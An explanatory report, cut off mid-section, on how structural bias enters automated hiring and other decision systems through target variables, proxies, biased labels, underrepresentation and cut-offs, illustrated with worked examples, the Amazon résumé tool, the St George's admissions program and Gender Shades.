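# How structural bias enters AI decision systems through training data, optimisation metrics and definitions of success

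## How can a decision system discriminate when nobody intends it?

An automated decision system is software that scores, ranks or sorts people in order to decide, or strongly influence, what happens to them, such as who gets an interview or a loan. Many of these systems use machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in records of past cases and applies them to new ones. They can disadvantage people who share a trait on which the law restricts unequal treatment, such as sex, race, age or disability (a protected group), even when nobody who built, bought or operates the software wanted that. This is called structural bias, a systematic disadvantage to a group that arises from how a system and its surroundings are arranged, whether or not anyone intends it.

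The standard analysis is Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst's *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2014), which argues that this kind of discrimination is almost always an unintended by-product of how people use an algorithm rather than a programmer's conscious choice. That makes its source hard to find and hard to explain to a court. The article, published in the California Law Review in 2016, takes employment as its main case. Employment is still a good place to begin because hiring software is now common and its workings are simple enough to follow.

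### Where software acts in hiring

*Help Wanted* (Rieke and Bogen, 2018) describes hiring as a funnel, a series of small decisions that ends in offers for a few people and rejection for the rest. Software can be used at any point in it. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, January 2025), a research survey, divides the process into four stages. In sourcing, algorithms determine who sees a job advertisement and which candidates appear in a recruiter's search. Screening tools then narrow the pool using résumés, questionnaires, games, chatbots and recorded video interviews. At selection, employers can buy background checks and tools that estimate what salary a candidate would accept. The survey also includes evaluation, which happens after hiring, because employees' ratings and length of service become the data for the next round of screening software.

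AI hiring tools rarely make the decision to hire someone, but they often automate rejections, as Rieke and Bogen point out, many of them before a recruiter has looked at the applicant. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* describes one typical process, in which an application goes to an outside vendor, the vendor's models make a prediction, and the employer receives a label of "recommend" or "do not recommend".

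Newer hiring products do more than label candidates. *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) reports that LinkedIn and many startups have built generative AI into sourcing, screening and interviews. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) traces a shift from ranked lists of candidates to agents, programs that keep track of a case, use other software and choose their next step. Zhao and Wei also object to calling all of this "matching", because finding jobs for a seeker, estimating whether someone meets the stated requirements and predicting whether a recruiter will reply are separate decisions that can go wrong in different ways.

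The share of employers using such tools is hard to establish. SHRM, the US association for human resources staff, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of the organisations represented, 39% used AI somewhere in human resources and 27% used it in recruiting, the most common area. Use in human resources was 60% among organisations with at least 5,000 employees and 33% among those with fewer than 100. These percentages only roughly describe US employers, because SHRM surveyed a professional panel, did not weight the answers, and gives 1,908 respondents in its text but 1,722 in its method note. According to SHRM, organisations that use AI in recruiting usually use it to write job postings, screen and match résumés, and schedule interviews.

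Some published figures are much higher. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, a survey of 1,000 US hiring managers by a company that sells résumé tools, reports that 73% of employers use AI in hiring decisions. Davis et al. give a reason to distrust such figures. One paid internet survey put AI use among businesses in general at about 88%, while a representative US Census survey put it at about 9% for 2024. Nobody can be sure that respondents in paid panels are really executives, and the person answering the Census survey may not know what the firm uses. The SHRM figures are more usable for recruiting, if only because their method is disclosed.

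The use of AI is uneven within firms as well. *When AI Enters the Hiring Funnel* (Liu, Eaton and colleagues, 2026) found that New Jersey employers made modest use of it, most in sourcing and least in collecting and assessing information about applicants. The same employer tended to use AI more for non-managerial vacancies than for managerial ones. Employers use AI partly to handle the volume of applications. In a British survey of over 1,000 human resources professionals, the *Resourcing and talent planning report 2026* (Hogarth and McCartney, 2026) found that 58% of employers reported more applications from unsuitable candidates, while 33% reported more from suitable ones.

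### Building a résumé screener

Suppose a company wants software to sort applications for customer service jobs. It first collects the résumés of past applicants and records of what became of each person, and someone chooses which years, offices and job titles to include. If the company used to recruit in only a few places, the data will include few people from the groups it overlooked, and the model will have few examples of good candidates from those groups.

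Next the company picks a target variable, the recorded outcome that the model will predict. The company wants to predict who will be a good employee, but its files don't record that directly. It has to use an outcome they do record, such as "was shortlisted", "stayed two years", "manager's rating" or "days late", or some blend of these. Each person's value for the target variable, such as "stayed two years: yes", is that person's label. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) uses punctuality to show how this choice can discriminate. If people with an immigrant background live further from work on average, and so face more traffic and worse train service, a company that defines good employees as punctual ones marks these people down even where they do better at everything else.

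The designer then chooses the inputs, the facts about each applicant that the model may use. The designer might keep qualifications, years of experience, gaps in employment and home postcode, and drop name, sex and date of birth. A postcode or a women's college on the résumé can still reveal which group an applicant belongs to, even though no column records it. An input that does this is called a proxy.

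With the table ready, an engineer fits the model. Write *x* for one applicant's inputs, *y* for the label (1 for a good outcome, 0 for a bad one) and *f(x)* for the model's score, a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *f* so as to make an objective as small as possible, usually the average error over all *n* records:

average error = (1/*n*) × the sum, over all records, of the error between *f(x)* and *y*

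In training, people choose what to average and how to count each mistake. An average gives every record the same weight. If 900 of 1,000 records belong to men and 100 to women, a change to the model that lowers the error by 0.02 for each man and raises it by 0.10 for each woman still lowers the average error by 0.008, so training will adopt it.

A manager has to set the model score above which the software recommends an applicant, and the number of interview slots often decides this cut-off. When the cut-off is high, a small gap between two groups' average scores produces a large relative gap in their pass rates. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width but one group's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower, a cut-off at the higher group's average passes 50% of that group and 38% of the other. A cut-off 1.5 standard deviations above that average passes 6.7% and 3.6%,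 so the lower-scoring group passes at little more than half the other group's rate.

Deploying the software involves choosing what recruiters see. It can show them a score, a rank or only a label, and it can hide everyone below a cutoff or list them last. Rieke and Bogen warn of automation bias, the tendency to give a computer's output more weight than it deserves. Because of this bias, a group with slightly lower scores may lose far more interviews than the difference in scores would justify.

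After a year or so, the company retrains the model on new records, and someone decides which outcomes to add. The company knows how the people it hired performed, but not how the people it rejected would have performed. So if the first model wrongly rejected a group of applicants, the new records contain no evidence of the mistake.

A manager who only wants to hire well could make every one of these choices. Several look like routine administration, and it would be unusual for anyone to discuss their effect on older applicants in a meeting.

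### Barocas and Selbst's entry points

Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, described the same process to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and grouped the dangers under four headings: defining the problem, learning by example, granularity and proxies. Zuiderveen Borgesius, who calls their article seminal, lists five because he separates two faults that fall under learning by example.

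Designers define the problem by choosing a target variable. According to the testimony, there are usually many reasonable definitions of a good employee, and each affects protected groups differently, often in ways that aren't obvious. Designers therefore have to consider the likely effects at the outset if they are to avoid them.

A system that learns from examples can discriminate when those examples reflect earlier prejudice. If managers rated disabled workers below colleagues who performed no better, the system cannot detect this and treats the ratings as accurate. It can also discriminate when the examples are a skewed sample. Barocas and Selbst imagine a job in which a few older employees excel, but with different credentials from the many younger employees who also excel. A model trained on those records will give little weight to the older workers' credentials, even though every label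 is correct.

Granularity problems arise when inputs are too coarse to tell people apart. For example, employers rely on the reputation of an applicant's university, which may indicate little about skill at the job. Members of some protected groups graduate from prestigious universities at lower rates, so an employer who relies on reputation overlooks more of the capable people in those groups. More detailed information might fix this, but it costs more to get than the university's name, which is free.

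Evolv, a company that predicted staff turnover for employers, found that the distance between home and workplace was among the best predictors of who would leave. Because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, distance could also act as a proxy for race. Evolv removed it from consideration for that reason, but other companies kept it.

Evolv's discovery poses a different kind of problem from the faulty ratings. Barocas and Selbst distinguish models that are "not good enough" from models that are "too good". Bad labels, skewed samples and coarse inputs produce models that misjudge people, and better data would in principle repair them. By contrast, distance from work did predict turnover, so a more accurate model would only have used it more effectively. When an advantage is unequally distributed, an accurate prediction passes the inequality on. Barocas and Selbst concede that there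 is no obvious way to say how closely an input must correlate with group membership before it becomes unacceptable.

Their headings have held up well, but they mostly cover what goes into a model, and none is devoted to the objective, the cut-off or retraining. Fabris and colleagues fill part of that gap by describing a feedback loop in which a dismissal shortens someone's recorded length of service, and the next sourcing or screening tool then learns to predict length of service.

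### What "structural" adds to "biased"

In everyday speech, a biased decision is one made by a biased person. Rieke and Bogen call this interpersonal bias and distinguish it from two other kinds. Institutional bias lies in an organisation's policies and culture. For example, a firm that rewards ambition in men and punishes it in women will end up with records in which men look like the better employees. Systemic or structural bias, in their usage, is the wider pattern left by segregation and unequal schooling. Structural bias as this report defined it at the start covers both of these, along with the technical choices that carry them into a score. These distinctions affect where to look for the cause, because an investigator who interviews everyone involved and finds no prejudice has ruled out only interpersonal bias.

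An employer could also use such a system to discriminate deliberately, by searching for inputs that correlate with race and hiring on those. Barocas and Selbst call this masking. They think it is less of a worry than unintended discrimination, because employment discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer gains little from an expensive way to hide it. This judgement about incentives seems sensible, but it is not based on measurement.

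Random error affects a group's recommendation rate less as the group grows, and it favours different groups from month to month. If a screener recommends half of every group on average, with luck deciding individual cases, the share it recommends will typically miss one half by about five percentage points in a group of 100 applicants, and by about half a point in a group of 10,000. A structural disadvantage keeps the same direction and size however many people apply, so it is easier to see in larger groups.

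US employment law makes a related distinction under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means using a seemingly neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group more than others. The employer may still defend such a practice as a business necessity. Most of what Barocas and Selbst describe would be disparate impact, if it fits either category.

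### Measuring a difference between groups

Any claim of impact must be supported by a number. Suppose that the customer service screener assesses 150 people and that, unrealistically, someone knows which of them could do the job well.

| Group | Applicants | Suitable | Recommended | Suitable and recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 60 | 50 | 45 |
| Women | 50 | 30 | 15 | 12 |

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the system recommends. For men it is 50/100, or 0.50, and for women 15/50, or 0.30.

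A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For women, this is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. The four-fifths rule, which Brightmine's *Study Finds Extensive Racial Bias by AI Hiring Tools* attributes to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, flags a position when the ratio falls below 0.8, so it would flag this screener. It is a rule of thumb, and in small groups chance alone can push the ratio below 0.8.

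Neither figure accounts for who was suitable. The true positive rate does, because it is the share of a group's suitable people whom the system accepts. It is 45/60, or 0.75, for men and 12/30, or 0.40, for women, so the true positive rate gap is 0.35. In this example, 60% of each group is suitable, yet a suitable woman is much less likely to be accepted than a suitable man.

The two kinds of measure can disagree. If the company reacted to the flag by recommending five more women, all of them unsuitable, the women's selection rate would rise to 0.40 and the impact ratio to 0.80. The flag would disappear, but the true positive rate gap would stay at 0.35 because it covers only suitable people. If instead 60 of the 100 men and 20 of the 50 women were suitable, and a flawless screener recommended exactly those people, the true positive rate gap would be zero. The impact ratio would be 0.40/0.60,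 about 0.67, so the rule would flag the position. Whether that flag is a false alarm depends on why a smaller share of women counted as suitable and who defined "suitable".

The measures also need different evidence. An employer can calculate selection rates from its own decisions if it knows each applicant's group. To calculate the true positive rate, it must also know who was suitable, and it seldom learns this about applicants it rejected. The usual substitute is the label in the historical records. If managers underrated women in those records, the calculation will count some suitable women as unsuitable and understate how many the screener missed.

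## How do past decisions teach a model to prefer one group?

A résumé screener trained on past shortlists predicts what the recruiters would have done. If those recruiters passed over qualified women more often than qualified men, the records have label bias, meaning the labels are wrong more often, or in a worse direction, for one group than for another. A model can apply that pattern to women in particular only if its inputs include gender or a proxy for it. In their 2015 testimony, Barocas and Selbst imagined an employer that had consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges and then trained software on those decisions. The software could repeat the biased rejections by using the college as a proxy for gender.

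The past decisions may not be the employer's own. *Algorithm-facilitated discrimination* (Sheard, 2025), a study of how Australian employers use hiring systems, reports that vendors usually get training data from third parties and can't audit it thoroughly. Vendors then typically adjust the system using the employer's workplace records, which are often a smaller dataset.

### A thousand applicants and one word

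Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and 200 people in each group are qualified. Recruiters shortlist 160 of the qualified men, 100 of the qualified women and nobody else. The selection rates are 0.32 for men and 0.20 for women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.625.

The company deletes the gender column and trains a model on these decisions. Suppose the model's only inputs are whether an applicant is qualified and whether their résumé contains a particular word, which appears on 60% of women's résumés and none of the men's. The word is unrelated to ability, and the recruiters treated women the same whether or not their résumés contained it. The qualified applicants then divide as follows.

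| Qualified applicants | Men | Women | Shortlisted | Shortlisting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the word | 0 | 120 | 60 | 50% |
| Without the word | 200 | 80 | 200 | 71% |

The 200 people shortlisted in the second row are 160 men and 40 women. A model that minimises its average squared error gives each applicant the shortlisting rate for their row, so a qualified person scores 50% with the word and 71% without it. If the company sets the cut-off at 60%, the model passes all 200 qualified men and the 80 qualified women who don't have the word. The impact ratio falls from 0.625 to 0.4, and the true positive rate gap rises from 0.30 to 0.60.

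Deleting gender failed because the word carried some of the same information. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) calls this redundant encoding and warns that months or years of someone's online activity can reveal their group even if nobody has identified which details give it away. Leaving the trait out is called fairness through unawareness, and *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, judges it generally insufficient for this reason.

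Deleting the gender column helped somewhat. If it had stayed, qualified men would have scored 80% and qualified women 50%, and no woman would have passed. Without the column or the word, every qualified applicant would have scored 65%, and all 400 would have passed. The word would have been harmless if the recruiters had been fair, for example by shortlisting 80% of the qualified people in each group. The shortlisting rate would then have been 80% with or without the word, and the model would have learned nothing from it.

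Although the software was trained on the recruiters' decisions, it treated women worse than the recruiters did. The scores themselves do not explain this, because qualified men average 71% and qualified women 59%, a gap of 13 points before rounding, while the recruiters' gap was 30 points. If the company had held a lottery in which each person's score was their chance of a place, it would have shortlisted about 143 men and 117 women, for an impact ratio of 0.82.

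The cut-off widened the gap because the software passed everyone with a 71% chance of being shortlisted and rejected everyone with a 50% chance. The recruiters had been inconsistent, missing 40 qualified men and shortlisting 60 women whose résumés had the word. The software removed that inconsistency by rejecting everyone with the word. It passed 280 people and the recruiters passed 260, so a shorter shortlist can't explain the change. With a cut-off of 45%, though, all 400 qualified people would have passed. Real models use many inputs, so their scores are more spread out and the effect of a cut-off is usually less abrupt.

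### What Reuters reported about Amazon

Sheard calls Amazon's résumé tool the best-known example of a discriminatory hiring system. The story comes from *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five anonymous sources who knew the project.

According to Dastin, Amazon's team began work in 2014 on models that rated job candidates from one to five stars. They built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and taught each to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The models learned from résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. The system marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".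 It gave little weight to common programming skills and favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appeared more often on male engineers' résumés.

Amazon made the programs neutral to the particular terms it had found, but Dastin's sources said the programs could still sort candidates in other discriminatory ways. A verb such as "executed" could be missed by this kind of fix because few people would think to put it on a list of gendered words.

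Besides showing bias, the tool often recommended unqualified people, and the sources said its results were almost random when Amazon shut the project down. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The sources also said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied solely on them. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its output. Axios' summary, *Amazon's AI recruiter favored men* (2018), includes both the dispute over use and the lack of useful candidates.

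Many later accounts are less careful, and some add details that change the explanation. The Spoke's *Is AI Sexist?* says the tool learned that "women's" correlates with rejection. That would make this a clear case of label bias, but Dastin does not report what outcome the models were predicting. *A Framework for Fairer Machine Learning in Organizations* (2020) cites the case as evidence that removing gender doesn't work, but Dastin does not report that Amazon had removed it.

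Some accounts contain smaller errors that oversimplify the story. Gizmodo called the 500 models 500 "iterations", which implies that Amazon tried 500 times to repair one program. Silicon Republic wrongly dated the end of the team to 2015 and wrongly attributed to Amazon the statement that recruiters looked at the recommendations. The title of Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* implies three years of use, which nobody reported. Amazon also kept pursuing the idea. Dastin mentions a new Edinburgh team focused on diversity, and ERE (2022), a recruiting trade site, described a leaked memo about a later system called Automated Applicant Evaluation.

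Biased labels could explain the reported facts, but so could other causes. The shortage of women's résumés could by itself have caused some of the preference for men, as the next section discusses. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) propose another possible cause in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*. If the data left out something relevant to the job that differed on average between men and women, a model could use the word "women's" as a proxy for it, even if every label was fair. Amazon's tool is therefore good evidence that a model can pick up gender from ordinary résumé text, but weak evidence about why the tool preferred men.

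### A copy of a biased panel

The labels are much clearer in an older case. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, studied how the school's assessors chose applicants for interview and wrote a program to imitate them. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988) reports that he adjusted the program until, by 1979, its gradings correlated 90–95% with the selection panel's. By 1982 it was doing all the initial screening.

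The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* reports that applicants could lose 15 points for having a non-European name and that women lost three on average. Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found the school guilty of discrimination after two of its lecturers complained. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their sex or racial origin.

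The program's match with the panel showed only that it copied the panel's decisions well, but administrators had taken it as proof that the program could replace human selectors. *A Blot on the Profession* points out that the program was "merely reflecting" bias already in the system, and that St George's had a better record on admitting ethnic minorities than most London medical schools. When some staff questioned the rules about names and birthplaces, Franglen replied that the rules came from data on earlier admissions and would have only marginal effects. Any model that learns from biased labels can be defended in the same way, because it will look accurate when tested against more of those labels.

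### Injecting bias into real applications

To measure how much of a bias a model inherits, researchers need to know what the labels would have been without it. Isley and colleagues therefore added the bias themselves. They took 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy for 2025–2026, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20, and treated those scores as the truth. They then raised the men's scores and lowered the women's by an average of *b* points, plus some random noise, trying values of *b* from 0 to 2.5.

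The models read the applications through text embeddings, long lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a document's content. The researchers left out gender and other explicit demographic fields. Even so, a simple model could tell men's applications from women's almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.6%. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen pair, here one man and one woman, in the right order; guessing gives 50%.)

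The researchers also made male and female versions of each application by swapping names, pronouns, titles and similar cues. They proved that when the added bias depends only on gender, the average difference between a model's scores for the two versions is

score gap = gap with fair labels + (bias in the labels × shift in apparent gender)

The last term is how much the swap changes the estimated probability that the applicant is a man. In the single-word example, that probability averages 0.71 for qualified men and 0.29 for qualified women, a shift of 0.43 when calculated from the unrounded values. Multiplying this by the recruiters' 30-point gap gives 13 points, as before. With the embeddings, the shift was 0.91, so the models reproduced about nine-tenths of the bias.

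The paper's introduction warns that models trained on biased labels can "inherit and amplify bias". The equation accounts for the inheritance, since the shift in apparent gender can't exceed 1. The amplification again depends on selection. When the researchers admitted the 20% of applicants with the highest predicted scores, the share of women fell steeply as *b* rose and was effectively zero at 2.5. That value is extreme, since it means a five-point gap between men and women on a scale where most applicants score between 10 and 17. The true quality of the admitted class also fell, because less qualified men displaced better qualified women.

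Even with gender cues redacted before the embeddings were made, models could still predict gender from subtler patterns in the writing, with an AUC of 81.3%. A redacted model will always pass a test that swaps names and pronouns, because its input doesn't contain them, but it can still mark women down based on the remaining patterns. An auditor who relied on the swap test alone would miss this bias.

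The researchers' own remedy instead starts with no information and adds only what admissions staff consider relevant. They worked with the staff to draw up a rubric of 396 measures, 335 from transcripts and the rest from recommendation letters, essays and résumés. Language models scored every application on each measure. A model trained on these rubric embeddings predicts the same biased labels as before, but it has much less information about gender (AUC 61.7%). Swapping the gender cues made almost no difference to its scores, and at every value of *b* it admitted the classes with the best gender balance and the highest true scores.

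Two other remedies did worse. One removes everything correlated with gender from the embeddings, which pushes each group's share of places towards its share of applicants, even if one group is better qualified. The other averages the predictions for the male and female versions, which penalised women in this case because the original model, given fair labels, had slightly favoured female versions. The researchers think the model had used gender as a proxy for relevant facts missing from the embeddings, so removing the preference made its predictions for women lower than their qualifications merited.

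The setting favoured the rubric, because the team had based it on the officers' scoring guide, revised it when its results differed sharply from their judgement, and then treated the officers' scores as correct. The researchers partly addressed this by also using first-year grades in quantitative courses for students who had enrolled in 2024. The rubric models still chose students with higher grades. The researchers found similar patterns with another embedding model, and when the added bias favoured white applicants. However, these results all come from one master's program, and employers seldom have anything as detailed as a transcript to score.

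### Does removing proxies remove useful information?

A common objection to removing inputs correlated with gender or race is that they may also help to predict performance. *A Framework for Fairer Machine Learning in Organizations* warns that removing them risks a significant loss of accuracy. In the single-word example, removing the word does reduce accuracy if accuracy means agreement with the recruiters. The average squared error among qualified applicants rises from 0.218 to 0.228. But when the error is measured against whether people were actually qualified, it falls from 0.132 to 0.123.

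Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, worked out when this happens. If, among people who are alike on every other input, an input is positively correlated with the recorded label and negatively with the true outcome, or the other way round, then predictions of the true outcome are at least as accurate without that input, under a mild assumption about the model's form. A similar result covers inputs that, like the word, have no relation to the true outcome.

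Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give a plausible explanation of how a feature can correlate in opposite directions with a recorded outcome and the true one. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed area, that person has probably offended less, because it takes fewer offences to build up the same record there. Yet the same person is more likely to be arrested again. Including the neighbourhood therefore improves a forecast of arrests but worsens a forecast of crime. Hiring could work similarly. If managers are reluctant to promote women, a woman with two promotions may well be stronger than a man with two, yet biased recruiters remain less likely to shortlist her.

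In health data, the same researchers could check predictions against a more direct measure of need. The label was future medical spending, so the problem was a badly chosen outcome more than prejudiced records, but the test of extra inputs is the same. A model with 150 inputs, including demographics and past spending, found fewer of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases than a model with 128 inputs about current health. This held at every program size they tried, and the smaller model also enrolled more Black patients. When Isley and colleagues added ordinary embeddings to their rubric, the combined model likewise predicted the biased scores better and the true scores worse.

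The objection still holds in other conditions. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that more information generally helps if the errors in the labels are random and unrelated to any input. It can also help when a proxy is strongly related to the true outcome. In their simulations with 25,918 felony cases, adding the neighbourhood improved predictions of crime once they assumed it had a large enough effect on offending. They had to assume this because nobody records all the crimes that people commit. Employers have the same difficulty, because they seldom learn how able their rejected applicants were.

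Some biased information is also too relevant to drop. In another version of their experiment, Isley and colleagues used labels that favoured business, economics and engineering majors, most of whom were men. An applicant's major belongs in any sensible admissions rubric, so the rubric model kept it and learned to overvalue it. Swapping gender cues still revealed no bias, but as the labels favoured these majors more strongly, the admitted classes became weaker than those chosen with ordinary embeddings.

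Correcting the labels would address this directly, but Barocas and Selbst concede that there is often no obvious way to remove past discrimination from historical data. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a small group, even one too small to train a model on, and using the results to decide which inputs to keep. An employer could give a work test to a few hundred applicants, including some its recruiters would have rejected.

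## What happens when a group is scarce in the training data?

A group is underrepresented when its share of the training data is smaller than its share of the people the system will judge. A company that used to recruit mostly men might have records of 900 men and 100 women, although half of its future applicants will be women. Even if every label is fair, a model trained on those records can be less accurate for women, either because the data includes too few of them or because the model applies a rule that only works for men.

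Small samples give unreliable estimates. Suppose the model estimates the share of people who stay two years, and the true share *p* is 50% for both sexes. The standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate from *n* records and the truth, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It is 1.7 percentage points for the 900 men and 5 points for the 100 women. The error may raise or lower women's scores, but either way the model ranks women less accurately and the company misses more of the good ones. The standard error depends on the number of records, not the group's share of them. With 10,000 women among 100,000 records, women's share would be the same, but their standard error would be only half a point.

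Extra records don't help if an input has a different meaning in each group and the mix of records stays the same. Suppose 40% of men with a gap in employment stay two years, compared with 70% of women, whose gaps more often come from looking after children. If gaps are equally common in both groups and the model can't tell men from women, it gives everyone with a gap the same score:

(0.9 × 40%) + (0.1 × 70%) = 43%

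With a cut-off of 50%, the company rejects all the women with gaps, although most of them would have stayed. With ten times as many records in the same proportions, the model would still give anyone with a gap a 43% chance of staying. Training it on equal numbers of men and women would raise that to 55%, but the software would then also pass the men with gaps, most of whom would leave. A gender column would let the model score the groups separately, although using one could count as disparate treatment. If a gap meant the same thing for everyone, the men's records alone would provide most of the information needed to score women.

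### Gender Shades

The best-known evidence on underrepresentation comes from face analysis. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. Existing test collections were poorly suited to finding failures on darker skin. In the two that the paper examined, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, and darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of one. Mislabelling a third of those women would add about 1.5 percentage points to a program's overall error rate, which a developer could easily overlook.

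Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a more balanced collection from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final classification of skin type. The error rates, in per cent, were as follows.

| Program | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
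| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Poor photographs don't fully explain these differences. The South African pictures were consistent in lighting and pose and included people of many skin types, yet Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in them and nobody else. Skin colour alone doesn't explain the results either, since Face++ did slightly better on darker men than on lighter men. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the training data may have lacked certain face shapes or ways of presenting gender that are more common among darker-skinned people, but this is an inference because the companies' documentation did not describe the training data. The researchers did directly measure the skew in public test collections.

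By August 2018 all three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not covered, misclassified 31% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. The quick improvement suggests that the errors were not technically hard to reduce, but it doesn't prove that missing photographs caused the original gap, because developers can improve a program in ways other than adding photographs.

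Attention has since moved to face recognition, which compares photographs to decide whether they show the same person. *FRTE Demographics*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, lists underrepresentation in training images as one possible cause of differences between groups, but attributes false matches mainly to anatomical similarity between faces. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to false matches, as of March 2026.

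### Deleting a group from the training data

To find out how much scarcity matters, researchers need to change the training data themselves. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, did this with seven datasets popular in fairness research. Five are tables covering income, reoffending, local crime, employment and credit, and two are collections of medical images. They set aside part of each dataset for testing and left it intact, so that they could still measure how a model treated people missing from its training data.

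The researchers removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the rest of the data. In separate runs, they kept everyone but changed 20%, 80% or all of that group's positive labels to negative, as a prejudiced assessor might. They also measured how well the inputs predicted group membership, and removed the most predictive inputs one at a time. The protected trait itself was never an input. They trained each model ten times and averaged the results.

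The table shows the gap in true positive rate. The models are logistic regression (a simple weighted-sum model) for the tabular data and neural networks for the images. The last column shows the AUC for predicting the group from the inputs, so a higher value means the inputs are stronger proxies for the group.

| Data and disadvantaged group | Original data | 80% removed | All removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped | Proxy AUC |
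|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income, women | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Adult income, unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Compas reoffending, Black defendants | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Local crime, non-white group | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Employment, non-white people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
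| German credit, people aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Chest X-rays, women | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Skin images, darkest skin types | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

Removing 80% of a group made no statistically detectable difference to the gap in any row. Flipping labels usually widened the gap far more. In the Adult data, which come from the 1994 US census, the model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. Only 11% of the women earned that much, so flipping a fifth of their positive labels changed about 2.3% of the women's records, or 0.7% of all records, yet it widened the gap as much as removing every woman from the data.

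A cut-off helps explain how so few changed labels could matter so much. Suppose the inputs reveal gender almost perfectly. A woman with a 60% chance of a high income has only a 48% chance of a high-income label, because one in five of women's high-income labels has been flipped. With a cut-off of 50%, the model rejects her and accepts a man with the same true chance. The same happens to every woman whose true chance is between 50% and 62.5%.

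Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the field overemphasises underrepresentation in training data, and describe its effects as minor even in extreme cases. Their results support this when only some of a group's records are removed, but the claim is too strong when all of them are. In the Adult data, the logistic regression's true positive rate for women fell from 0.53 to 0.41 when the training data contained no women. The gap in true positive rate between men and women grew from 0.10 to 0.30 with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and from 0.08 to 0.25 with a support vector classifier. An employer entering a new labour market might well have no records for some groups.

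In other cases, removing the whole group narrowed the gap. For unmarried people in the Adult data, it fell from 0.36 to 0.29, and with a random forest from 0.31 to 0.16. This is probably because 45% of married people in the data earned over $50,000, but only 7% of unmarried people did. A model trained without unmarried people can't learn that difference, so it gives them higher scores and correctly identifies more of the high earners among them.

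### Proxies and the spread of label bias

Label bias widened the gap between groups most when group membership could be inferred from the inputs. When Ceccon and colleagues flipped all of women's positive labels to negative in the Adult dataset, the true positive rate for women fell from 0.53 to 0.05, while men's barely changed. Flipping labels had less effect on the gap when they removed the inputs most closely correlated with gender.

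The Compas results show why a small gap can be misleading. The positive outcome there is not reoffending, and the inputs reveal little about race. Flipping every positive label for Black defendants left the gap at 0.15, slightly below where it started. But the true positive rate fell from 0.68 to 0.07 for Black defendants and from 0.85 to 0.22 for white defendants. The model could not easily separate the groups, so it applied much of the bias to everyone. An auditor who looked only at the gap would have missed that the model wrongly classed most people who did not reoffend as likely to do so.

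### When more records make matters worse

A company that finds few women in its training data may add more records of women. If those records have biased labels, the model may treat women worse than if it had no data on them.

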